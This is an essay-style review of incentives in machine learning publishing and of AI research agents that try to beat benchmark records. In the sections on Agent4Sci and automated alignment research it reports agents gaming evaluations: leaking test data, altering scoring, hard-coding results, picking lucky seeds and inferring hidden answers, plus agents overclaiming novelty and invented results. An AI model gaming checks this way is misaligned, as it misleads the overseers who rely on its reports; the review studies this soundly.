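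Yang and colleagues suggest that reviewers can check a claim that a benchmark is faulty, but can hardly check a claim that the field should work on something else. This is a plausible reason for authors to propose fixes, the safer and more common kind of paper. Yang and colleagues' own paper also proposes a fix, recommending changes to the position tracks. Their data give little sign that reviewers preferred fixes, since the average ratings were almost the same, 6.24 for fixes and 6.29 for new directions. However, the sample leaves out withdrawn papers, so it can't settle whether reviewers had a preference.

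People who check other researchers' results have had an even weaker claim to credit. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026), an announcement about the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, says that reproducibility studies fare badly when the field judges by novelty, because they don't propose new designs or beat records. The challenge began in 2018 as an experiment in which volunteers, many of them students, tried to reproduce published papers. It became an official NeurIPS track in 2026.

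A reproduction must first pass review at TMLR, and the organisers value a careful failure to reproduce a result as much as a success. The first official track has 16 papers, which are published in TMLR rather than in the NeurIPS proceedings. Their authors therefore get a NeurIPS presentation but not a NeurIPS paper, while benchmark makers get both.

### The case for publishing failures

Researchers often abandon a new method that doesn't beat the state of the art. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, argue that the field should publish some of these failures. They call a result negative if it fails to reject the usual null hypothesis of a methods paper, which is that the new method is not significantly better than existing ones on a relevant set of problems.

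They think the field wastes a lot of work because groups can't see what others have already tried. A simple calculation shows how it can also be misled. Suppose 20 groups independently test the same useless idea, and each has a 5% chance of seeing a significant improvement by luck. The chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

If only successes get published, readers will probably see one paper in favour of the idea and none of the failures.

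Karl and colleagues also argue that benchmark gains are a poor guide to practical value. They cite a 2021 review of machine learning for detecting COVID-19 or predicting its course, which found 2,212 relevant studies and closely examined the 62 most promising. None of the models in those 62 studies was fit for clinical use. This is good evidence that a high score doesn't prove a method is useful, though it doesn't show that lower-scoring methods would have helped patients more.

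Negative results are hard to interpret because a new method can fail for reasons unrelated to the idea, such as a programming error or poor tuning. A success at least shows that the method can work under some conditions. To show that an idea doesn't work, an author has to rule out many such mistakes, which could take more effort than setting a record by a small margin.

Papers submitted under NeurIPS's Negative Results type need more than a disappointing score. Reviewers look for a surprising result on an important question, with an analysis of why it happened. One of the examples is a 2016 paper that used experiments and theory to show that the usual explanations for why models work on new data couldn't account for neural networks. Such results are valuable, but they differ from the ordinary failed methods that Karl and colleagues especially want people to publish. A graduate student who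 spends six months on a reasonable idea that turns out slightly worse than the state of the art still has no obvious way to publish it at NeurIPS.

Competition also discourages people from sharing failures, because a group that reveals a dead end saves time for rivals chasing the same record. Karl and colleagues describe an economic model in which publishing negative results can benefit both researchers and society, provided that the winner doesn't take everything. Specialist outlets haven't solved this problem. By 2024, a journal for negative results in language processing and machine learning had seen little recent activity, although two workshops on the subject had fared better.

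### Why hedging alone doesn't pay

Authors could make records less misleading, without running new experiments, by describing them modestly. Oh suggests that authors whose method has a narrow or uneven lead should say that it "achieves lowest average error" or ranks first on a particular benchmark. They would also report how often the method wins and how large the gains are.

But an author who does this alone may lose to one who doesn't. Suppose two equally good papers compete for one place, and reviewers slightly favour bold claims. The table uses invented numbers to show the chance of acceptance for the author who does this.

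| First author's choice | Second author is bold | Second author hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Bold claim | 50% | 60% |
| Hedged claim | 40% | 50% |

The first author gains ten points by being bold, whatever the second author does. If both are bold, they have the same chances as if both had hedged, but readers get two exaggerated papers. Oh therefore wants conferences to change the rules for everybody.

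Such a rule would have to catch exaggeration fairly often. If a bold claim adds $g$ points to the chance of acceptance when nobody objects and costs $L$ points when a reviewer does, hedging pays only if

$$cL > (1-c)\,g$$

where $c$ is the chance that a reviewer objects. With $g$ at ten points and reviewers catching half of the exaggerated claims, any penalty above ten points is enough. If they catch one in ten, the penalty must exceed 90 points, which is more than the author's whole chance of acceptance. Oh asks reviewers to check whether a paper's language matches its statistics, and to stop routinely demanding comparisons with the latest state of the art. Both would help, but a sentence in the guidelines that few reviewers apply would leave the incentive much as it is.

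### Checklists and the example of medicine

Oh models a common rule on clinical medicine, which uses two tools. CONSORT lists what authors must disclose about how they ran a trial. GRADE rates the quality of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. Doctors might have excellent evidence that a drug shortens a cold by an hour and still not recommend it. Similarly, a machine learning paper could have strong evidence for a gain that is too small or too narrow to justify switching methods.

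NeurIPS already requires a checklist with every paper, covering matters such as reproducibility, ethics and effects on society. Oh complains that such checklists help others repeat an experiment but don't address whether the results justify a claim of superiority. He would add a question about how robust the conclusions are.

In its guidance for authors, reproduced in *paper information checklist*, NeurIPS acknowledges that they may fear reviewers will use disclosed limitations as grounds for rejection. It promises to tell reviewers not to penalise honesty, and it does so, adding that a "no" on the checklist is usually not a reason to reject a paper. This protects candid authors, but it also means that an author can often admit to missing evidence and keep the bold claim in the abstract.

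The datasets track offers some evidence that compulsory disclosure works better than voluntary disclosure. In 2025 authors had to supply basic machine-readable information about their datasets. In the first round of submissions, 11.9% lacked details of the licence and 3.5% lacked a web address. Few authors completed an optional part about how they collected the data and what biases it might have. NeurIPS (2026) has since made that part compulsory for new datasets. The comparison isn't quite fair, because supplying a web address is much easier than investigating bias, but it supports Oh's view that recommendations alone change little.

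Medicine also benefits from broad agreement that a treatment succeeds if it makes more patients well sooner, as Karl and colleagues point out. A checklist can't create such agreement about benchmarks, so a fully honest report of a result can still concern a benchmark that nobody should care about.

### Leaderboards that show more than a rank

Oh argues that more leaderboards could publish margins of error with almost no extra effort, as Arena and FEV-Bench already do. Authors would then find it harder to present a tiny lead as a victory, and readers could see when several models were effectively tied.

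Margins of error don't seem to stop people from caring about rank. Arena published them while companies were privately testing several versions of their models and choosing which to release. A company can still announce first place and leave out the margin.

Showing several measures would reward a wider range of work. In the earlier example of a company sorting customer messages, the five models ranged from 78% accuracy at $100 a month to 92.1% at $6,000. Each more accurate model cost more, so on a leaderboard that showed both accuracy and cost, no model would be worse than another on both. The maker of the small 85% model could show that no other model matched its accuracy for the price.

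When a leaderboard reports several measures, such as accuracy, speed, memory and fairness, more authors can claim to be best at something, because they can choose the most flattering measure after seeing the results. Users can weigh the measures by their own priorities, but reviewers lose the simple test of a paper's importance that made records attractive.

### Limits on the number of papers

AI has made papers much easier to write, and some organisers have responded by changing what an author can get credit for. The position track at NeurIPS now requires people to write most of the final text themselves. NeurIPS (2026) decided to ask for evidence of this from 123 submissions, or 12.7%, and to reject those whose authors couldn't provide it. ACL Rolling Review (2026) adopted a new submission policy from October after receiving about 17,000 papers in May, 38% of them from authors with no available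 publication record.

The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limits each author to five submissions for the 2027 meeting and makes the submissions public under the authors' names (*STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*). An author must also explain each paper in a video, because AI now lets people write up important results that they don't understand. This requirement makes credit depend on understanding a result as well as having one. A similar requirement could be useful in machine learning, where an author can set a record without knowing which change produced it.

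The preprint server arXiv has allowed each submitter only two papers a month since 1 October 2026. Limits like this make authors choose which papers to submit, but don't set criteria for the choice. An author who believes reviewers want record scores may submit the paper with the higher score instead of a careful negative result.

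## What do AI research agents do when told to beat the best published result?

They often succeed if they can start from the code of the method they have to beat, and most of what they do is ordinary engineering. An agent typically receives a paper, its code and data, and a metric to improve. It edits the code, trains the model and checks the score on validation data. If the score has gone up, it keeps the edit and builds on it. If not, it returns to the earlier code and tries something else. For current code $c_t$, an edited version $c'$ and a score $s$ where higher is better, the rule is

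$$c_{t+1} = \begin{cases} c' & \text{if } s(c') > s(c_t) \\ c_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Researchers call this hill-climbing, and DARPA's speech groups did much the same by hand. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoResearch, a 630-line program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that has a language model run the loop unattended. The original version ran each experiment for five minutes on one graphics processor (GPU).

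### Agent4Sci

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, tried the loop on 25 tasks from 20 benchmarks in 11 scientific fields. The tasks include forecasting the carbon in forests, spotting dead trees in aerial photographs and cleaning up signals from a search for dark matter. The team wanted benchmarks with public code, a usable test set, room for improvement and a model that trains within six hours on one GPU. Only 10 of the 497 papers in the 2025 NeurIPS datasets track qualified. For each benchmark, the team reran the best published model and used the score from that rerun as the one to beat.

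Four agents took part: Anthropic's Claude Code, running either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each run had eight H200 GPUs and 12 hours, with no human help. The instructions called the agent an AI scientist and told it to "hill-climb the metrics specified" until time ran out. Zhong and colleagues measured the gain over the baseline score $b$ as

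$$\Delta\% = 100 \times \frac{s-b}{|b|}$$

with the sign reversed for metrics where lower is better.

At least one agent beat the published best on every benchmark. The average gain was 10.4% for Opus, 9.6% for Sonnet, 6.8% for Gemini and 4.4% for Codex. Single runs were less dependable, with Opus finishing below the baseline on two benchmarks and Codex on four.

Two benchmarks, PFDelta and Mars-Bench, account for more than half of Opus's average, which falls to 5.4% without them. Sixteen of the benchmarks come from conference tracks for new datasets, and 13 date from 2025, so other researchers had had little time to improve on the original results. On ProteinGym, which has an established public leaderboard, the agents started from the top-ranked method, and the best agent improved on it by 1.1%.

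Poor tuning in the source papers doesn't seem to explain the gains. Those papers tuned ten of the 20 baselines and used fixed settings for the other ten. Opus gained an average of 5.0% over the tuned baselines, excluding PFDelta and Mars-Bench, and 5.8% over those with fixed settings.

### Where the gains came from

One Mars-Bench task is to find cone-shaped landforms in images of Mars. The published baseline used RetinaNet, an object detector from 2017. Opus replaced it with Faster R-CNN, from 2015, and the detection score rose from 16.5 to 30.4. This is a large and possibly useful improvement, but anyone who works on object detection would know both methods.

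In PFDelta, a neural network predicts the state of an electricity grid. The score is the power-balance loss, which measures how far the prediction violates the physical requirement that power flows balance at every point in the grid. Opus added a squared version of the power-balance loss to the training objective, changed the weighting of the original objective, and changed how the learning rate falls over time. The loss dropped from the baseline's 0.39 to 0.14, an improvement of 64.4%.

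Zhong and colleagues regard the new training objective as a real insight into the problem, but Opus didn't find it reliably. Its four runs gained 64.4%, 65.3%, 32.5% and 29.4%. On Mars-Bench, where any competent engineer might try another detector, all four runs gained between 44% and 48%.

The team also ran Opus with the same time and hardware but allowed it only to search for better settings. The table compares this with ordinary runs and with a run in which Opus had extra guidance.

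| Benchmark | What the model does | Tuning only (% gain) | Ordinary runs, average of four (% gain) | With guidance, one run (% gain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAT | Classifies brief events in the sky | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| DART-Eval | Predicts DNA activity | 2.7 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
| TIDMAD | Cleans dark-matter signals | 3.5 | 7.5 | 30.0 |
| CheMixHub | Predicts properties of chemical mixtures | 1.4 | 11.6 | 23.1 |
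| Mars-Bench | Finds and outlines landforms on Mars | 4.3 | 45.9 | 61.4 |
| PFDelta | Predicts the state of a power grid | 4.6 | 47.9 | 91.0 |

Tuning in the narrow sense therefore accounts for less than half of the gain on most of these benchmarks. Much of the rest came from other standard changes, such as using a larger network, switching to a newer pretrained model or adding a term to the training objective. Changes specific to the scientific problem were rare.

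Other studies found similar habits. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports that an agent beat published records for predicting molecular properties through what it calls "Kaggle-style" optimisation rather than architectural breakthroughs. *1GC-7RC* (2026) covers 245 agent runs on seven tasks. Codex won four of the tasks, and every win involved blending several models.

The agents were also poor judges of their own originality. Claude Code repeatedly presented a cosine learning-rate schedule, a standard way of reducing the size of a model's updates during training, as a creative breakthrough. Agents usually tried varied ideas in the first few rounds, then found one that worked and spent the remaining hours tuning it.

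### Gaming the evaluation

Before the main study, Zhong and colleagues gave an agent 12 tasks from five benchmarks, with the code and data as originally released. On five tasks, the agent gamed the evaluation severely. It reported only favourable parts of the test, used information from the test set, changed how the score worked, or wrote results directly into the program. The team notes that this need not involve bad intent, since research code often lacks a clear metric, a fixed data split or a complete scoring script.

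The team then rebuilt every task so that the agent had only training and validation data. A separate agent, in a separate environment, scored the finished model on the test set, and a third agent read the full record of the run to look for misconduct. The auditing agents flagged no runs under this protocol.

The default auditor was Claude Opus, which might have been lenient with its own family of models. To check this, the team had auditors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each examine the same 40 runs. All three cleared every run and caught the five known cases from the pilot. This is good evidence that the protocol stops obvious cheating, though Zhong and colleagues can't rule out subtler kinds. It doesn't show that the agents had become more honest, because the new set-up removed most of the opportunities to cheat. The new set-up also took a lot of human work, since two reviewers checked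 every rebuilt task.

### Asking for better ideas

Zhong and colleagues next wrote three short guides for the agents. One told the agent to review the literature before touching the code, act as a "crazy research scientist" who despises tuning, and try its boldest ideas first. Another explained how to keep all the GPUs busy. The third made the agent stop every hour and ask itself whether a specialist would find its current work interesting.

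Opus's average gain rose from 10.4% to 20.1%, and Codex's from 4.4% to 8.1%. Opus improved on 18 of the 20 benchmarks, though its median gain rose less than its average, from 5.6% to 8.5%.

Some of the new ideas were clearly better. For forecasting forest carbon, Opus had first combined 14 copies of the published model, which took about 49 GPU-hours to train. With the guides, it switched to a design that predicts the whole series in one pass instead of step by step. Eight of these models took under six GPU-hours to train in total, ran about 500 times faster than the original and had a much lower error.

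The guided result on PFDelta, a 91% reduction in loss, is harder to interpret. Opus realised that the power-balance loss needs no labelled examples, because it follows from the laws of physics, and made it the main training objective. Starting from the network's prediction, it then adjusted the voltages until the equations nearly balanced. But the team acknowledges that an ordinary numerical solver solves grids this small exactly, and the benchmark doesn't measure running time. A neural network's main advantage over the solver here is speed, so a method that does some of the solver's work can score much better without being more useful.

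For a longer test, the team moved to a grid with 2,000 connection points, penalised slow methods and gave guided agents three days. Codex's method, which used a network to give the solver a head start and set the number of solver steps for each case, cut the loss by 99.5%. Opus cut it by 88% and spent the last 60 hours mostly adjusting learning rates. More time could also make results worse. On the carbon benchmark, Codex blended 1,449 sets of predictions and cut the validation error by 37%, but its test result was 25% worse than the baseline. The paper is inconsistent about whether that test score belongs to the whole blend or to a single model.

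### When the winning method is missing

Agents in Agent4Sci begin with a working copy of the best method. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) instead requires agents to come up with their own. It takes five papers that major conferences singled out in 2025 and keeps the data, scoring scripts and older methods, but removes the method that each paper introduced.

Garikaparthi and colleagues found that an agent running GPT-5 beat the older methods in only one of 15 runs, by 11.5%, and completed about a quarter of the sub-tasks on average. The successful run also beat the original paper's method, which was hidden from the agent. That paper was an ICML spotlight on explaining time-series models. The researchers describe this as a gap between capability and reliability, and found a similar gap with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

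The contrast with Agent4Sci fits the idea that agents are better at improving a method than at inventing one, but it is weak evidence because ResearchGym used earlier models and gave its agents one GPU instead of eight. *MLS-Bench* (2026) makes a closer comparison. Its agents had full code for existing methods, yet when asked for a new algorithm they usually failed to match the best human one. They were better at tuning and at applying known techniques. Once the benchmark no longer limited model size, some agents beat the human record simply by submitting a larger model.

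Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Designs AI*, measured how original the agents' methods were. They collected 327 human entries for six tasks and described each method as a list of choices, one for each part of the system. The distance from an agent's method $a$ to the nearest human method is the number of parts $v$ where the choices differ:

$$d(a) = \min_{h}\sum_{v} \mathbb{1}[x_v(a) \neq x_v(h)]$$

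Nearly half of the agents' methods were the same as a human method in every part, and more than 70% differed in at most one part. The agents matched or beat the human record in 10 of 72 set-ups, eight of them on one task, classifying emotions in text.

Yang and colleagues also report that 96.8% of the methods fell within the space of human designs. This figure is less damning than it sounds because the team added any new choice an agent made for an existing part to the space, so only a method with a different overall structure could fall outside it. Human methods can't serve as a comparison because they define the space. A fairer test would build the space from papers up to some date and see how far later human papers depart from it. Most of those later papers might also change only one part.

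### Does variety pay?

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine learning tasks. All six used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor, so they differed mainly in how they decided what to try next. Each ran three times per task, with 100 experiments per run.

The simplest agent, AutoResearch, keeps any change that improves the score. Its average improvement was 0.192 on a scale where 1 is the full range of the metric. The best agent, a much more elaborate system that explores several branches of ideas at once, averaged 0.193. Agents that tried more kinds of solutions didn't score significantly better.

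An agent told to raise a score has little reason to look for variety if variety doesn't raise the score. But whether variety helps seems to depend on the task. AutoResearch did well on tasks where many small changes helped and got stuck on tasks where few did. Zou and colleagues built an agent that starts like AutoResearch but broadens its search when progress stops, and it beat all six.

### Agents and the wrong metric

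Chandran and colleagues ran AutoResearch for 12 weeks on Amazon's book recommendations, with more than 220 experiments. One of their two systems sorted books into groups, subgroups and finer subgroups. Its main metric was a weighted average of how similar the books were within groups at each level:

$$0.5\,L_1 + 0.3\,L_2 + 0.2\,L_3$$

The agent found it could raise this score by making the groups smaller. At the deeper levels, many groups contained a single book, which made them perfectly coherent but useless for browsing. The engineers limited the number of levels and added a measure of whether the groups were usable. In 15 runs, the agent never met the targets for coherence, genre and group size at the same time, and it never checked whether the targets were compatible.

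Chandran and colleagues call this metric fixation and say the agent treats the metric "as ground truth, not as a design choice". But the agent's job was to improve the score, and the study's design prevented it from changing the evaluation. An employee in the same position might have complained, but the researchers didn't invite the agent to do so.

Their other system is a counterexample. It recommended books that customers were likely to buy next, using records of which books people had bought together. About 83% of the catalogue had no such records, so the system left those books out. During an experiment on something else, the agent noticed the gap and built a way to include the missing books using their text, which raised coverage 5.8-fold. Nobody had asked for this, and wider coverage can lower the score the agent was meant to raise. The agent could notice the gap because its instructions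 happened to include statistics about the data.

### Alignment research as a score

Anthropic has tried the same approach on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and the strong model learns from them. The score is the share of the lost performance that a training method recovers:

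$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model trained by the method} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. When the team tried one of the top methods with a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. The agents also gamed the score in ways nobody on the team had predicted, by picking lucky random seeds, exploiting patterns in the data that had nothing to do with supervision, and working out some of the hidden answers from changes in their score. The 0.97 is therefore a much better measure of how well agents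 can raise this score than of how close the supervision problem is to being solved.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner made the score harder to game in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Their agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, trained small models to avoid ten faults such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each fault, the agents had to improve results on three to five benchmarks at once. The score was the geometric mean of the shares of possible improvement achieved on each benchmark, so a method that achieved 40% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. The agents never saw the test examples, and a further benchmark stayed hidden from them.

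The leading method for each fault beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. For seven of the faults, the team collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea each time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

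The agents relied heavily on familiar methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used the same basic approach, taken from the leading paper on the subject. The team caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

### Lack of insight or a narrow request?

Agents may tune because they can't produce a better idea or because they weren't asked for one. A human engineer with 12 hours to raise a score would probably tune settings and blend models too. Agent4Sci has no human comparison, so it can't show whether specialists would have behaved differently.

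In Agent4Sci, the same model produced better ideas when it was given the guides, which suggests that the request matters. But the guides also made the agent read the literature and use its GPUs more efficiently, and the team didn't test these parts separately. The team also wrote the guides after watching agents fail on the same benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the request. In two extra runs, an agent could go ahead with a method only if a language model judged it novel enough. The winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas were rated 36 and 41. The agents scored at least as well on the benchmarks as before. In a separate test based on conversations, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. So these agents could produce less familiar methods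 when required to. But two runs is a very small sample, and an agent that needs a judge's approval may learn to describe ordinary methods in ways that the judge rates as novel.

Other results suggest that the agents lack insight. ResearchGym and *MLS-Bench* explicitly asked agents for new methods and mostly got weak ones. An agent that calls a standard learning-rate schedule a breakthrough has also misjudged what is new, whatever its instructions were.

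An experiment to separate the two explanations would change only the goal and keep the model, tasks, reading and computing time the same. Half the agents would have to raise the score. The others would have to find out something about the problem that a specialist would want to know, and support it with a test that could have proved them wrong. Human researchers would do the same tasks under both instructions. Specialists would judge all the results without knowing who produced them or under which instruction.

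If agents tune because they are told to raise the score, their findings should improve greatly when the goal changes, and people told only to raise the score should tune as much as agents do. If agents tune because they lack insight, their findings should still be much worse than those of people given the same new goal. Both explanations could be partly true, and the sizes of these differences would show how much each matters.

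The experiment would need many runs because agents find insights unpredictably. Opus found the key idea on PFDelta in two of four attempts. Detecting a rise in that rate from 50% to 80% by the usual statistical standards would take nearly 40 runs under each instruction. At Agent4Sci's 96 GPU-hours per run, that is more than 7,000 GPU-hours for a single benchmark.

Wen and colleagues suggest that trying many different directions might replace good research taste, if taste just means choosing directions that end up scoring well. That could work when the score captures what people want, but it didn't in the case of Amazon's book groups.

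### What a record signals when it costs 12 hours

*AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a recent conference paper, gets its code running and tries to beat its main result. It succeeded on 105 papers, improving results by nearly 10% on average and taking about five hours per paper. Li and colleagues say the system went beyond tuning and redesigned algorithms and architectures. Zhong and colleagues count many architectural changes as standard engineering, so the two groups disagree partly about what to call these changes.

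These are real improvements for anyone who uses the models. A better forecast of forest carbon is just as useful if a machine found it overnight. But reviewers also treat a record as evidence that the paper contains a good idea, and cheap records weaken that inference. Suppose a share $g$ of new methods contain a useful idea, and that useful and useless methods set records with probabilities $r_1$ and $r_0$. Then

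$$P(\text{useful} \mid \text{record}) = \frac{g\,r_1}{g\,r_1 + (1-g)\,r_0}$$

The table uses invented numbers, with one new method in five containing a useful idea.

| Cost of engineering | Useful methods that set a record | Useless methods that set a record | Chance that a record-setting method is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Low | 90% | 80% | 22% |

In the second row, a record tells a reviewer almost nothing, because 20% of all methods are useful anyway.

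The problem could shrink if everyone used agents. Once an agent has improved the existing record, a useless new method can no longer beat it through engineering alone. The three-day runs suggest that the easy engineering gains often run out quickly. Records would be least informative while some researchers use agents to improve their own methods but compare them with older results that no agent has improved.

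Authors could fix this by giving the old method the same help:

$$\text{gain from the idea} = s(\text{new method after agent's work}) - s(\text{old method after agent's work})$$

Suppose the published record is 80 and a new method scores 83, an apparent gain of three points. If 12 hours of an agent's work raises the old method to 84 and the new one to 85, the new idea adds about one point. This comparison would also have exposed the badly tuned baselines that Rendle and colleagues found in film recommendation. Running eight H200s for a day would be a modest cost for a large company but a high one for many university groups.

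A record score is a number that other people can check, but the complete papers that some agents now write are harder to check. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes an evaluation of one such agent, the AI Scientist, in which four of seven manuscripts contained wrong or invented numerical results. It warns that cheap research can grow faster than people's capacity to judge it independently. *AI-Augmented Science and the New Institutional Scarcities* (2026) makes a similar argument about publication in general, and says benchmarks lost some of their value as a signal early because of leaked test data and results nobody could reproduce.

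Wen and colleagues expect the main difficulty in alignment research to shift from coming up with and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't overfit. Amazon's engineers had already made this shift when they looked at the groups behind a rising score, saw that many held only one book, and changed the agent's objective.

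## Would AI trained on the field's past verdicts mistake benchmark gains for importance?

It could, but there is little direct evidence either way. Researchers have trained models that predict fairly well which papers people will cite. The two studies that then used such models to generate research ideas did not check whether the models favour a paper simply because its abstract claims a record. Other experiments from 2026 show that AI agents are better at raising a score than at explaining a phenomenon. This weakness is related, but an agent that tunes a model because it was told to raise a score has not necessarily mistaken the higher score for an important result.

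### Three routes

An AI could come to mistake benchmark gains for importance through its objective, its training text or a reward model. Agent4Sci's agents had a score as their objective, and they mostly made standard engineering changes. Language models are also trained on many abstracts that present record scores as achievements. Developers can also train a system against a reward model fitted to past acceptances or citations, which reflect the field's preferences. The table gives a prediction for each route and a result that would count against it.

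| Route | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The score is the objective | The agent chases scores when told to and stops when the goal changes | It goes on chasing scores after people give it a different goal |
| The training text treats records as achievements | A model overrates record claims even when it has no score to raise | Adding a record claim to an abstract does not change the model's rating |
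| The judge learned from acceptances or citations | Training on those verdicts increases the preference for record claims, and systems trained against the judge make more such claims | The preference is no stronger after the training than before |

One system can be subject to all three influences, so researchers would need to test the same model before and after it is trained on citations. Any preference for record results that the model had before this training probably came from the text, and any increase afterward probably came from the citations.

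### A judge trained on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, made the most ambitious attempt to train such a judge. They define the potential impact of a paper $p$ as the total number of citations it can expect:

$$\text{impact}(p) = \mathbb{E}[c_1(p)] + \mathbb{E}[c_2(p)] + \mathbb{E}[c_3(p)] + \cdots$$

where $c_t(p)$ is the number of new citations in year $t$ and $\mathbb{E}$ marks an expected value. "Scientific taste" then means skill at recognising and proposing work with high impact in this sense. The definition rules out an important paper that few people cite.

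The team started with 2.1 million papers posted on arXiv up to the end of 2024. They paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, and labelled the one with more citations as the better paper. They kept a pair only if the gap was at least eight citations and at least 30% of the higher count, which rules out a pair with 100 and 80 citations, for example. This produced 720,341 pairs, of which 83% came from physics and only about 10% from computer science.

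The judge is a language model that reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning and picks one. It gets a reward of 1 if it picks the paper with more citations and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

For the main test, the team used 1,000 new pairs with larger citation gaps and asked about each pair twice, swapping the order of the papers the second time. An answer counted only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The table gives results for the larger of their two main models, which has 30 billion parameters.

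| Test | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Main test, all fields | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Papers from 2025 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Mathematics, after training on computer science only | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Physics, after training on computer science only | 64.4 | 70.9 |
| Biology preprints | 65.0 | 70.6 |
| ICLR review scores | 76.8 | 88.5 |
| Online attention | 78.1 | 86.3 |

The judge therefore learned something that carries over to later papers and other fields, though the gain in biology is small and rests on 160 pairs. Famous names don't explain the improvement either. Accuracy still rose by 8 to 12 points when both papers in a pair were linked to the same academic or had closely matched topics.

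The ICLR test is easier than it sounds because, as with *PaperScorer*, it uses only extreme cases. The team kept the highest- and lowest-rated tenth of each year's submissions and dropped papers on which reviewers disagreed. The two papers being compared typically differed by 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. The team counted citations to the 2025 papers in July 2026, so the citation test measures early attention rather than lasting influence.

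GPT-5.4, which had no special training on citations, scored 81.6% on the main test. On computer science papers it beat the trained judge, 87.5% to 83.5%. Its training data may have included text about some of these papers written after they became well known. Still, ordinary training text evidently contains much information about what computer scientists cite, so a model could learn a preference for record benchmark results even without special training on citations.

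### From judge to idea generator

Tong and colleagues next used a smaller version of the judge to train a model that proposes research. The generator reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes eight possible follow-ups, each in the form of a new title and abstract. The judge compares every pair of these, 28 comparisons in all, and each idea earns its share of wins:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{number of the other ideas it beats}}{7}$$

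An idea that beats five of the other seven earns about 0.71. Training makes the winning kinds of idea more likely.

To evaluate the result, the team asked three other language models which of two ideas would get more citations and took a majority vote. The larger generator's ideas beat those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. When the team repeated the training with an ordinary language model as the judge, the figure was 73.0%. Since 50% would mean no improvement, most of the gain came from training a model to win comparisons judged by another language model, and did not depend on citations.

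Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of the ideas. This matters more for a generator than for a judge. A judge can reasonably use a strong result reported in a real abstract to predict citations, because there is usually an experiment behind it, but a generator can write that an idea achieves a strong result without anyone running an experiment.

### Taking the results out

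In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) object that Tong and colleagues' judge is sensitive to surface cues, such as the phrasing of results and the popularity of a topic. They don't test this, but they designed their own system to avoid it. They took about 100,000 computer science papers from 2010 to 2024 and had a language model extract each paper's research goal and central idea. They told the model to leave out results, comparisons with other methods and claims of superiority.

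They sorted the papers into five categories by average citations per year, from almost none to 40 or more. A model trained on the papers' goals and ideas picked the right category for 48.0% of new papers, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 without such training. The trained model was at most one category off 90.6% of the time.

They then trained an idea generator, first to imitate the ideas in real papers and then to earn high ratings from the citation model. Three OpenAI models evaluated whether each generated idea was at least about as impactful as the real paper's idea for the same goal. By majority vote, 30.7% of the original model's ideas met this standard, compared with 26.6% after imitation training and 51.7% after the final training. The fully trained generator scored highest with all three evaluators, but its pass rate was 81.8% with GPT-4.1 and only 19.9% with GPT-5.1, so the order of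 the generators is much more believable than any of the percentages.

Given the goal of detecting faked faces from several kinds of camera, the generator described, in one idea, a network that achieves "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets". The claim was empty because nobody had built the network. The prompt had also banned the phrase "state-of-the-art".

The claim probably didn't come only from the citation training, because the team had tried to remove such language from the examples. The generator may have learned it from earlier training on ordinary text, or from examples that the cleaning missed, and the reward may then have reinforced it. Samples for two other goals contain no such claim. Finding out whether training on citations makes the problem worse would require counting these claims in thousands of ideas from before and after the training.

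### What else citations measure

Citations partly measure a topic's popularity. Kale and colleagues also tested much simpler models that only weigh the words in a text. One of these predicted the right citation category 34.5% of the time from the research goal alone, compared with about 20% for guessing among five categories of similar size. Adding the idea raised its accuracy only to 36.2%. The team didn't run their full model on goals alone, so it is unknown how much of that model's accuracy came from the topic.

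Popularity and importance overlap, since many people choose topics they think matter. But a judge that rewards popular topics would steer a generator towards crowded areas. Tong and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing papers within a subfield. Kale and colleagues reduce it by fixing the goal before the generator starts, although they don't adjust their citation counts for subfield.

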